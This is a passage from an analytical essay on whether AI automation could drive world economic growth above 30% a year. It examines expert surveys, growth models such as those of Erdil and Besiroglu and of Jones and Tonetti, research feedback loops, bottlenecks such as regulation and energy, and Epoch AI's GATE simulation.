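| All 11 combined | 2.3% | 1.15 | 3.8% |
| Published result | 2.1% | 1.1 | 3.5% |

Davidson says that every expert was 90% sure growth would average less than 5%. The most optimistic of the 11 seems to have had a 90th percentile slightly above 5%, but none of the fitted curves has one above 6%.

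Based on the published figures, 30% growth is 25 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal curve gives it a probability of around 10^−140. That figure depends on the choice of curve, since the experts gave no percentiles beyond the 90th. A Cauchy distribution with the same median and 90th percentile, which is also bell-shaped but has much fatter tails, gives growth above 30% a probability of about 0.5%. It fits the middle of the distribution less well, putting half the probability between 1.6% and 2.6%, compared with 1.4% to 2.8% for the normal curve. But this difference is small compared with the increase in the probability of growth above 30%, which is nearly 140 powers of ten.

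The Modeling Uncertainty Project concluded that all but two of the 11 distributions were approximately normal, but its test results don't support this. Nine of the 11 have low p-values, which are evidence against normality under the hypothesis stated on the slide.

Davidson accepts that the answers are strictly compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, but he doubts that the experts meant this. He is probably right, since an economist who took a growth explosion seriously would probably give a 90th percentile well above 4%. The survey supports a low probability, perhaps well below 1% for most participants, but we can't tell from it whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

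The experts also had little reason to think about a growth explosion. The survey showed them growth rates from 1900 to 2000 and began with a warm-up question about recent American growth. It included nothing about the acceleration of growth before 1900 or about AI. On average, the experts rated their own expertise 6 out of 10, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specializing in it. Long-run forecasting of world output is hardly a field of its own, so better-qualified people may not have been available.

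An early plan for the survey, *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, divided the century into four periods, ending with 2075–2100. Separate answers for that last period would have shown whether anyone expected growth to change late in the century. An average to 2100 partly hides such a change.

Climate researchers took the survey as a warning that they had underestimated growth. Kenneth Gillingham, one of its authors, said in ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects* that very high growth was much more likely than many climate scientists had assumed, and called this worrying. But even the survey's 90th percentile, 3.5% a year, is far below 30%. At 3.5%, income per person would rise about 22-fold over 90 years, compared with 6.5-fold at the mean.

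### A later survey that asked about the tails

Rennert and colleagues interviewed ten specialists in economic growth for about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. The specialists, whom other economists had recommended, included Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon, Charles Jones and Pietro Peretto. The researchers asked for the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of income per person in the developed countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. This survey therefore avoids two weaknesses of the earlier one, which lacked specialists and did not cover outcomes less likely than one in ten.

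It also tested the experts on 11 questions whose answers the researchers already knew, such as past growth in particular regions, and gave more weight to experts whose stated ranges contained the true answer about as often as they should. Six of the nine who took the test passed, which is a good result for such panels. But 11 questions are too few to show whether an expert's 99th percentile is accurate.

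Most of the experts expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. Their combined answers give a 1% chance that long-run growth will exceed 4.4% a year and a 1% chance that it will be below −0.6%. When asked what would produce the high figures, they most often named rapid advances in technology. The upper tail is somewhat fatter than a normal curve's. A normal curve through those two percentiles would put the 99.5th percentile at 4.7%, whereas Rennert and colleagues calculate 5.1% from the experts' answers, which is still very far below 30%.

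The researchers then dropped one expert's answers, which allowed for the end of civilization, because those answers pulled the combined range towards extreme values. They also used the simulated growth paths of Müller, Stock and Watson, but capped any that went beyond both historical experience and the experts' long-run range. The upper limit was 7.0% a year for a 50-year period, which Equatorial Guinea achieved between 1958 and 2008, and 5.1% for the longest periods. Growth of 5% a year until 2300 would multiply income by more than 800,000 and give the average person over $10 billion a year, which the researchers found implausible.

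The caps changed fewer than 1% of the simulated values at each end and are reasonable for pricing carbon. But they make the final projections useless as evidence against a growth explosion, because a rule based largely on the fastest growth any country has sustained excludes much faster growth by assumption.

Most newer projections show growth slowing. Liu and McKibbin review the literature in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* and find general agreement that growth in world income per person will keep slowing. The reasons they list are ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. Their own projections run to 2050 and come from a model of many countries and industries. They find that forecasts for rich countries tend to agree, while those for developing regions vary considerably. When forecasts make similar assumptions about technology,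 their agreement is little extra evidence that any one of them is right.

### The case for the recent record

The best argument for these methods is that their data are better. Statisticians have measured most of the world's output directly since 1950, whereas most of the long series consists of rough estimates. The advantage is smaller for the first half of the twentieth century, for which Müller, Stock and Watson have figures for at most 52 of their 113 countries, but even those figures are far better than any for the year 1000.

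Methods based on recent data have also done better at forecasting recent growth. Müller and colleagues refitted their model to data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997 and compared its forecasts with what happened over the following 20 to 40 years. In all six comparisons, actual growth on the global path fell between the 20th and 41st percentiles of the forecast, so the forecasts were a little high. The forecasts for individual countries were worse with data ending in 1977. About half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of the range predicted for their position relative to the global path, though the later forecasts were reasonably accurate. Roodman's model also overpredicted growth in this period, by much more. None of these tests included a change in growth comparable to the industrial revolution, so they show only that the method works while growth is steady.

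The steadiness of growth since 1900 is harder to dismiss. In the figures that Müller and colleagues use, income per person in the developed countries grew by 1.2% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.0% from 1931 to 1960, 2.9% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.4% from 1991 to 2017. Over that time electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, cars and aircraft replaced horses and ships, and computers spread to nearly every office. Some early enthusiasts expected these technologies to transform the economy, yet growth averaged less than 3% a year in every period. Someone who expects AI to raise it to 30% needs to explain why AI would have a so much larger effect than these technologies did.

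Electricity and computers may even have kept growth at 2%. If ideas get harder to find, growth would have slowed without major new technologies, and AI could likewise only maintain the usual rate. This is a good reason to expect little change from AI that makes people more productive, as earlier machines did, but a weaker one if AI could replace people in most jobs. Since 1900, output has always depended on human workers, who cannot be built as machines can, and forecasts that take labor from a population table assume that this will still be true in 2100.

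## When AI automation would speed up growth, and what could stop it

If machines could do every job, an economy could expand its workforce by building more machines. Labor would then grow with output again, as it did before the demographic transition, when bigger harvests led to bigger populations. Davidson imagines AI robots that can do any human task more cheaply than a person. Total labor is then human labor plus robots, and part of each year's output goes into building more robots. More output means more robots, which produce more output and more ideas.

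In most growth models, AI automation would speed up growth. The models differ on how much of the work machines must take over first, and much of the dispute over AI and growth is about what happens when machines can do almost all of the work but not all of it.

### Machines that build machines

In the simplest case machines replace workers perfectly, so output is

*Y* = *A* × *K* + *E* × *L*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *E* are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models with AI, interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. An extra laptop is useless without someone to use it, but here an extra machine always adds *A*. As machines multiply, human work becomes a negligible part of output, and growth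 approaches

*s* × *A* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest and *δ* is the share of machines that wears out each year.

Growth of this kind can be slow. American capital was worth about three and a half years' output in 2019, giving an *A* of 0.29. If people invest 25% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by only about 2% a year. Growth of 30% a year needs an *A* of 1.4, at which a machine produces its own value in under nine months. If technology raises *A* by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate rises without limit, though output stays finite at every date.

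Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be. Their model leaves out technological progress altogether and gives labor an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

With 20% of output invested, the limit is about $15,000. That is also roughly the estimated cost of hardware as powerful as a human brain, if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and AI software uses its hardware as well as the brain uses its own.

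The estimate only just meets the condition, so small changes matter. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, people would have to invest everything they produce. If 30% of the hardware and other capital wears out each year, the required investment share doubles to 40%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would be ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. In the model, growth can explode without faster research if AI workers are cheap enough, but the model doesn't establish that they will be.

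### Why an elasticity of substitution above 1 matters

Perfect replacement is more than these models need. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another, and a standard equation for output with two equally weighted inputs is

*Y* = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The table shows output when labor stays at 1 and only capital grows.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
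|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of capital can more than double output, because labor runs short. With an elasticity of 2, each additional machine adds at least a quarter of a unit of output. Capital can then sustain growth without more workers or better technology, as long as investment outpaces wear and tear. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas equation, in which inputs have fixed exponents. Output still has no ceiling, but each extra machine adds less than the last.

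The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is probably below 1 today. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. AI would therefore have to change how production works for capital to drive growth by itself, because adding more of the present kind of equipment would not be enough. That change could come without a sudden breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek point out that if people can build machines that do all work at some fixed cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying.

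### When machines also do research

Explosive growth is possible even with an elasticity of exactly 1 if capital does enough of the work in both production and research. Suppose the human workforce is constant, and

*Y* = *A*^η × *K*^α

change in *A* = *c* × *K*^β × *A*^φ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is now the level of technology, *K* is capital including AI systems, and *c* is a constant. The exponent α is capital's share in production, β is its share in research, and η measures how strongly technology raises output. As before, φ is the returns-to-research parameter, which is lower when ideas get harder to find.

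If capital grows in proportion to output, the first equation makes *K* proportional to *A*^(η / (1 − α)). Substituting this into the second equation and dividing by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(ηβ / (1 − α) − (1 − φ))

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires

ηβ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

The left side is the extra research that each 1% increase in technology makes possible by raising output and therefore capital. The right side is the extra research needed to keep technology growing at the same rate. If φ is −2, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States, and η is 1, the right side is 3.

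| Case | α | β | Left side | Accelerates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's capital share | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| Research mostly automated | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | No |
| Production mostly automated | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
| Three-quarters of each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | Exactly at the limit |
| Nearly full automation of both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |

Even if machines did all the research (β = 1), α would have to exceed two-thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu derive nearly the same threshold, 0.68, by assuming that research draws directly on output.

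The condition doesn't determine when growth would reach 30%. When η is 1, output follows the one-variable equation from the historical models, with *B* equal to β − (1 − α)(1 − φ). Nearly full automation of both production and research gives a *B* of 0.6, close to Roodman's estimate for the past twelve thousand years. Growth would then take about 50 years to rise from 3% to 30%. If machines do most of production but only 40% of research, *B* is 0.1 and the rise would take about 300 years. These figures leave out the jump in growth that would probably occur when machines first became good substitutes for workers, which could matter more than the later acceleration.

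Automating research alone could still produce a temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of these chips had been doubling every ten months. The difficulty of finding new ideas might also rise more slowly for AI than for people. The average ability of human researchers seems to fall as more people go into research, whereas a laboratory can copy its best AI system as often as it likes.

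Some growth theories imply that even automating research wouldn't speed up growth. A company profits from an invention only until someone else makes a better one. If AI speeds up research, each invention goes out of date sooner, so companies have less reason to invest in the next. Aghion and two colleagues describe a case in which partly automating research lowers growth. Governments that wanted faster growth could presumably offset some of this lost incentive by funding research with public money.

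### Automating tasks one at a time

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published that result in 2019. Their main model divides production into many tasks that all contribute to output. Machines can do some of the tasks and only people can do the rest, and an abundance of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. A weak link is a task that output depends on but that improves slowly.

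Suppose machines can do a share *b* of the tasks, and capital is so plentiful that those tasks never hold up production. Output is then

*Y* = *L* / (1 − *b*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is *L* / (1 − *b*)². It can be no more than 4 times *L* when machines do half the tasks, 100 times when they do 90%, and 10,000 times when they do 99%. Part of the gain arises because people who no longer do the automated tasks can concentrate on the remaining ones.

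If machines take over only a fixed set of tasks, output rises towards a new limit and the extra growth stops. Growth lasts only if machines keep taking over more tasks. When machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year in the long run. For output to grow by 30% a year, they would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year, which would cut the human share of tasks from half to 1% within 30 years.

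A temporary boost can still be explosive if it happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that leaving only a tenth of today's tasks to people could raise output a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.5. Spread over 17 years, that averages 30% a year. But this assumes practically unlimited machine input, so people would first have to build vastly more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

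### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure the strength of the weak links with American data. Charles Jones, who also worked on the task model, expects them to matter. He notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near that much more productive (reported in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do almost instantly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

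Bottlenecks in other tasks can strongly limit the gains from automating one. If software accounts for 2% of spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an infinite supply of free software would make the economy only about 2% richer, or 4% once the people who used to write it had moved to other work.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people improve at different rates on each task, and a company switches to machines when they become cheaper. The switch brings no immediate gain, because the two costs are equal at that point, but gains follow because machines improve faster than people do. In the data, machine productivity appears to have grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, growth in American businesses' total factor productivity (output growth that extra capital and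 labor don't explain) would have been 87% lower between 1950 and 2023.

They then make automation depend on new ideas, which in turn depend on automated research, and run the model forward with two calibrations. The first extends the historical trend of American private business, and the feedback raises growth only to 2.5% a year by 2075. The second assumes the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Incomes in the model then become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

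The weakest part is the measurement of past automation. No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over each year, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that their numbers may change. Less than three weeks before the 29 March version of their paper, Coey (2026) wrote in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the paper projected output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

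The result depends mostly on how the model is calibrated. Past automation rates come from a time when engineers had to design a new machine for each job, but AI that learns many jobs at once might spread faster than computers did. Bayesian Investor makes roughly this objection in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30% by then. Jones and Tonetti have a strong case that partial automation will disappoint, but a weaker one that automation will remain partial for decades.

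### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much faster result by treating research as a network of fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better chips run more AI researchers, which improve software, and better software lets the same chips run even more AI researchers. Alongside this technological loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

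A simplified version with two fields, software and chips, shows how a loop can work even when neither field could sustain it alone. Let *r* be the percentage by which a field's technology eventually improves when its research input rises by 1%, and let *f* be the share of its research that AI does. If research input depends on the product of software and chip efficiency, progress accelerates when

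*r*(software) × *f*(software) + *r*(chips) × *f*(chips) > 1

If *r* is 0.8 for software and AI does all of the software research, the first term is 0.8, so software progress would fade on its own. Trammell and Korinek infer an *r* of about 5 for chips from the long record of Moore's law. If AI does just 5% of chip research, that adds 0.25, bringing the total to 1.05, which is enough for progress to speed up. Higher output would strengthen the loop further by paying for more chips.

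The estimate for chips assumes that chip research gained nothing from progress elsewhere, so it may be too high. The example still shows why Davidson and colleagues find that a little automation outside software matters so much. In their own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are for AI progress, which may not raise output at the same speed.

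Bottlenecks slow this process but don't necessarily stop it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that their result still holds if task automation advances fast enough. The task model has the same requirement, because its growth depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why running more copies of an AI system may not be enough. A model that counts only the quantity of research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That seems implausible, so AI systems have to become able to do more kinds of research task, as well as doing the same ones more efficiently.

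*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of people, computing power or data could each stop the loop, although higher output could pay for more computing power and data. Both sides accept that weak links matter and that removing them all would make growth explode, but they disagree about how fast the last ones will disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed from decades of economic history, and Davidson and colleagues from recent AI trends. Neither record includes an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

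### How Erdil and Besiroglu rate the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They find the argument based on increasing returns moderately strong, and give some weight to the one based on rapid growth of a digital workforce. They find the one based on a temporary boost from partial automation least convincing. For each objection, they estimate the probability that it would prevent explosive growth once AI could do most human work.

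| Objection | Chance it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The incentives to use it are enormous |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | The world uses little of what exists |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks add the most output |
| AI systems don't reliably do what people intend | 10–33% | Many tasks would have to stay with people |
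| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Agencies' past errors show little bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output anyway |
| People prefer human-made goods | 1–10% | Such goods are too small a share |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None could replace workers in general |
| Physics sets limits | 1–10% | The limits are still far away |

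Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33% to 66%) if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be 24% at the midpoints of the rating ranges, and between 9% and 57% across them. Erdil and Besiroglu reach even odds by arguing that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because if large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. The argument is reasonable, but much of the final probability depends on it, and they don't estimate how strong the correlation is.

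### Regulation

Governments could limit the training of large AI systems, stop developers from using copyrighted data, or require that judges and doctors be human, which would create a weak link by law. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that, to stop the speed-up, such rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades, even as better software made AI cheaper to train and harder to monitor. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the restrictions.

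Davidson argues that a single country without such rules would be enough. This works arithmetically if that country can grow fast enough. For example, if it produced a tenth of world output and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would exceed 30% after about seven years.

But regulation could prevent explosive growth without stopping automation. A hundredfold increase in output over 40 years averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a transition of 30 to 40 years possible, though they expect most of the growth to come near the end, when machines take over the last tasks. Rules that only slowed those final steps could therefore greatly reduce the peak growth rate. For this reason, their rating of 10–33% looks somewhat low.

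### Energy, land and materials

An economy growing by 30% a year would soon need far more energy and materials unless it became far more efficient. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. Rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so the main obstacle to getting more of them is the energy needed for mining and refining. Land is a tighter constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up areas at about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in proportion to output, 30% growth would fill the rest in 16 years. Those 16 years would still count as explosive growth, and nobody expects factories to need land in fixed proportion to their output.

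Resources can also slow growth before they run out. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, so capital's share, α, can rise to about 0.95 if machines do all the work and the resource share stays constant. When technology improves at a steady rate, long-run growth is that rate divided by 1 − α. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is a third. Growth of 30% would need technology to improve by 1.5% a year. The economy would take time to reach that pace, because machines would first have to become productive enough to reproduce themselves that quickly.

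Resources' share of income might not stay constant. If machines can't easily replace resources, that share will rise as machines multiply, and resources will eventually determine how fast the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu try to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Since the farming era, growth has sped up by a factor of about 30, and one new bottleneck, population, has appeared. Applying a simple statistical rule to this record gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower because they see so much spare land and energy, but those resources can't support growth until someone builds the mines and power stations to use them.

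The speed of construction may be the harder limit. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, with help from foreign technology. Davidson argues that complex systems can grow faster, since some companies grow by 30% a year and bacteria can double in ten minutes. China seems the more relevant example, because bacteria feed on nutrients that are already there, and a company growing by 30% hires workers and buys parts from an economy growing by 3%. Growth of 30% for a whole economy would be about three times China's rate, and only AI labor could close that gap.

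### Experiments that take time

Drug trials, crop tests and tests of new materials take time however fast the researchers think. If half of a project's time goes into experiments that nobody can speed up, instant thinking makes the project only twice as fast. Running more experiments at once helps, but not when one experiment depends on the results of another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* applies this concern to AI research, where the usual models assume that ever more AI researchers can work in parallel.

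Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which technology has a maximum growth rate, however many researchers there are. Automating research would then bring technological growth closer to that maximum but could not make it explosive. They also suggest that research may need information that only everyday economic activity produces, such as how a product performs in use. In that case, a million virtual researchers would eventually run out of new things to learn from an economy that was still growing slowly.

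These are good objections to forecasts that rely on research alone, but they are weaker if machines also do the work in factories, on building sites and in offices. The earlier calculation gave 20% growth with technology improving by only 1% a year, because most of the growth came from building more machines. Fast growth without much new technology would mean making far more of existing goods, and demand for them might run out. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone in a rich country the living standards of its wealthiest residents would raise output enormously without any new inventions. But once everyone had caught up, further growth would depend on research again.

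### Demand for human work

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have long played better. They may also keep wanting human teachers, therapists, carers and priests. Those services would then remain weak links even if machines could provide them well, because customers are partly paying for a human.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the task formula to consumer spending. The table shows how many times output could rise if people moved into the work left to humans and machines supplied unlimited amounts of everything else.

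| Share of tasks that must stay human | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 2,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 100 times | 8 times |

They regard 5–10% and an elasticity of about 0.7 as realistic, which makes the objection look weak. They add that output has risen by a similar factor, a thousandfold or more, since the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's figures show a rise of only about a hundredfold since 1820, so this comparison gives less support than they claim. In the least favorable case in the table, an eightfold rise would have to happen within eight years for growth to average 30% a year.

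The elasticity is also a guess, because no one has observed what people buy when nearly everything except human attention costs almost nothing. As machine-made goods got cheaper, a larger share of spending would go to human services, and growth would increasingly depend on those services, which machines couldn't speed up. A preference for human work is therefore unlikely to prevent a burst of very fast growth, but it could end one. That possibility matters for forecasts of sustained explosive growth, but not for forecasts of a single year above 30%.

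## Simulating when AI would speed up growth

The conditions for acceleration show whether AI could make growth explosive, but not when. To estimate a date, forecasters simulate the automation of work year by year, starting from today's computing power and spending. Some use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, run the model thousands of times with random draws, and turn the runs into dates and probabilities much as Roodman did. Others run the model once for each set of assumptions, which produces scenarios without probabilities.

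### A small example

Most of these models assume that AI systems trained with more computation can do more kinds of work. Researchers measure computation in floating point operations (FLOP) and adjust it for improvements in software to get effective compute. For example, if a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double.

*GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an Epoch AI economic model, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It also estimates that better software halves the computation needed for a given result about once a year. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the computation used to train leading systems doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about nine each year.

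Suppose, for illustration, that growth passes 30% once training runs reach some unknown size between 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP, and that a forecaster considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely. The simulation repeatedly draws a size from this distribution and calculates how long effective compute takes to reach it.

| Growth of effective compute | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
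|---|---|---|---|
| Ninefold a year | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Threefold a year | 2031 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Either, with equal chances | 2029 | 2035 | 2046 |

Every run eventually reaches the threshold because the forecaster capped the requirement at 10^38 and assumed that computing would never stop growing. The zero probability of never reaching it therefore comes from the forecaster's assumptions, as do most of the differences between the dates.

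The example also leaves out the cost of the chips. *GATE* assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows by nearly 30% a year, so if all AI computing grew as fast as training runs have, spending would have to more than triple every year. Starting from about $200 billion in 2024, it would exceed world output in a little over five years. The ninefold rate therefore can't last long unless output also grows much faster, which is why fuller models include the economy that pays for the computing.

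### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson built such a model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and much of *GATE* follows it. The two most important inputs are the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all the tasks in question, and the smaller amount needed to train AI that noticeably affects the economy. The ratio between them is the FLOP gap. The wider this gap, the earlier automation starts and the more gradually it proceeds.

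Davidson used Monte Carlo simulation. His best-known result was a median of about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The simulation gives probabilities for how long automation would take, but forecasting world output requires further assumptions. The probabilities depend on Davidson's judgment, since there were hardly any data on how much computation full automation would take.

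*GATE* reports that his median for that requirement was 10^36 FLOP. If the gap were a factor of 10,000, AI would have little effect on the economy until training runs reached 10^32 FLOP, about two million times the largest run at the start of 2025. Yet *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. Better algorithms since 2023 explain only a small part of this discrepancy, so either his estimate of the requirement was too high or the gap is wider than a factor of 10,000.

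The model's starting point is also out of date. Davidson estimated the returns to chip research from graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022. The leading AI laboratories have more than doubled their staff each year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Forecasters can now measure the length of tasks AI can complete, so they depend less on comparisons between computers and the brain.

### How GATE works

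GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates the world economy in one-year steps, each with five parts.

1. **Investment.** An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and software research. The planner knows how AI will develop and maximizes people's welfare over time.
2. **Effective compute.** The new chips add to the existing stock, of which 30% wears out each year. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. Both kinds of research get harder as they advance and eventually reach a ceiling.
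3. **Automation.** Part of the effective compute trains a larger AI system, which can do a larger share of tasks. Between the start of automation and its completion, every tenfold increase in training automates the same share. With a FLOP gap of 10,000, that is a quarter of the tasks not automated at the start.
4. **Output.** The rest of the effective compute runs AI systems, which the model counts as digital workers. Output depends on capital, with an exponent of 0.35, and on all labor tasks together, with an exponent of 0.65. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.
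5. **Reinvestment.** Higher output gives the planner more to invest the following year.

Using more computation per task can partly replace a larger training run, because an AI system can try a problem many times or reason for longer. In one of the paper's examples, using a hundred times as much computation per task expands what AI can do as much as a training run ten times as large. But this works only up to a point, and it makes each digital worker more expensive.

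The feedback works through the number of workers. Technology outside AI stays fixed, partly because letting AI improve it could make output infinite, which the method for finding the planner's best choices can't handle. Growth therefore tends to level off after full automation, whereas it can keep rising in models where machines also do general research.

### GATE's growth paths

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default inputs, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI that can do about 50–70% of tasks. On the default path, growth is 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

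The table, calculated from the output equation, shows why partial automation has such a large effect. It gives the most that output could rise with unlimited digital workers and no extra capital. "Strongest weak links" means an elasticity of about 0.17, the lowest the model allows.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Default | Strongest weak links | Default, but workers can't change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
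| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 70% | 7.3 times | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 6 times | 10 times |

If AI went from doing almost nothing to doing 30% of tasks in three years, the 1.8-fold rise would average about 22% a year, close to the default path. Over ten years, it would average 6%. The shares Potlogea and Ho report therefore apply only when automation is very fast.

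Automation is fast in the model because the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output and fifty times the planned cost of OpenAI's Stargate data centres. This spending pays off in the model because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could take over much of their work. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain the gap between the model and actual investment. It seems at least as likely that investors know of obstacles the model leaves out. Either way, the model's dates aren't reliable, because its path starts with investment far above the actual level.

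### What slows the model down

Potlogea and Ho find that even with much stronger weak links, growth typically still accelerates a lot within the first five years. The table suggests that this also depends on how fast automation happens. With the strongest weak links, going from almost no automation to 30% in three years adds about 10% a year, which is fast by historical standards but well below the threshold for explosive growth.

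They then add three assumptions that slow growth. The planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of AI research, as companies might when competitors copy their ideas. The planner also believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two together cut AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still far above the real figure.

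The 50% chance in that run describes the planner's belief. This belief makes the planner more cautious for a while, but in the simulated world AI always goes on to automate everything. A Monte Carlo forecast built on this version of GATE would therefore need a separate probability that automation stalls permanently before it is complete.

Adjustment costs are another brake, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers. If a year's purchases equal a fraction *x* of the existing stock of computing, the model multiplies their ordinary price by

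((1 + *a* × *x*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χ* × *a* × *x*)

where *a* is the adjustment time in years and *χ* measures how steeply costs rise. At the defaults of 2 and 4, adding as much computing in one year as the world already has costs 10 times the ordinary price. Raising *χ* to 5 makes that 24 times, while raising *a* to 4 years makes it 39 times. Adding half as much costs only 3.75 times the ordinary price at the defaults. Steeper costs therefore give the planner a strong reason to build more slowly, and would probably delay fast growth more than prevent it.

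### Which results are probabilities

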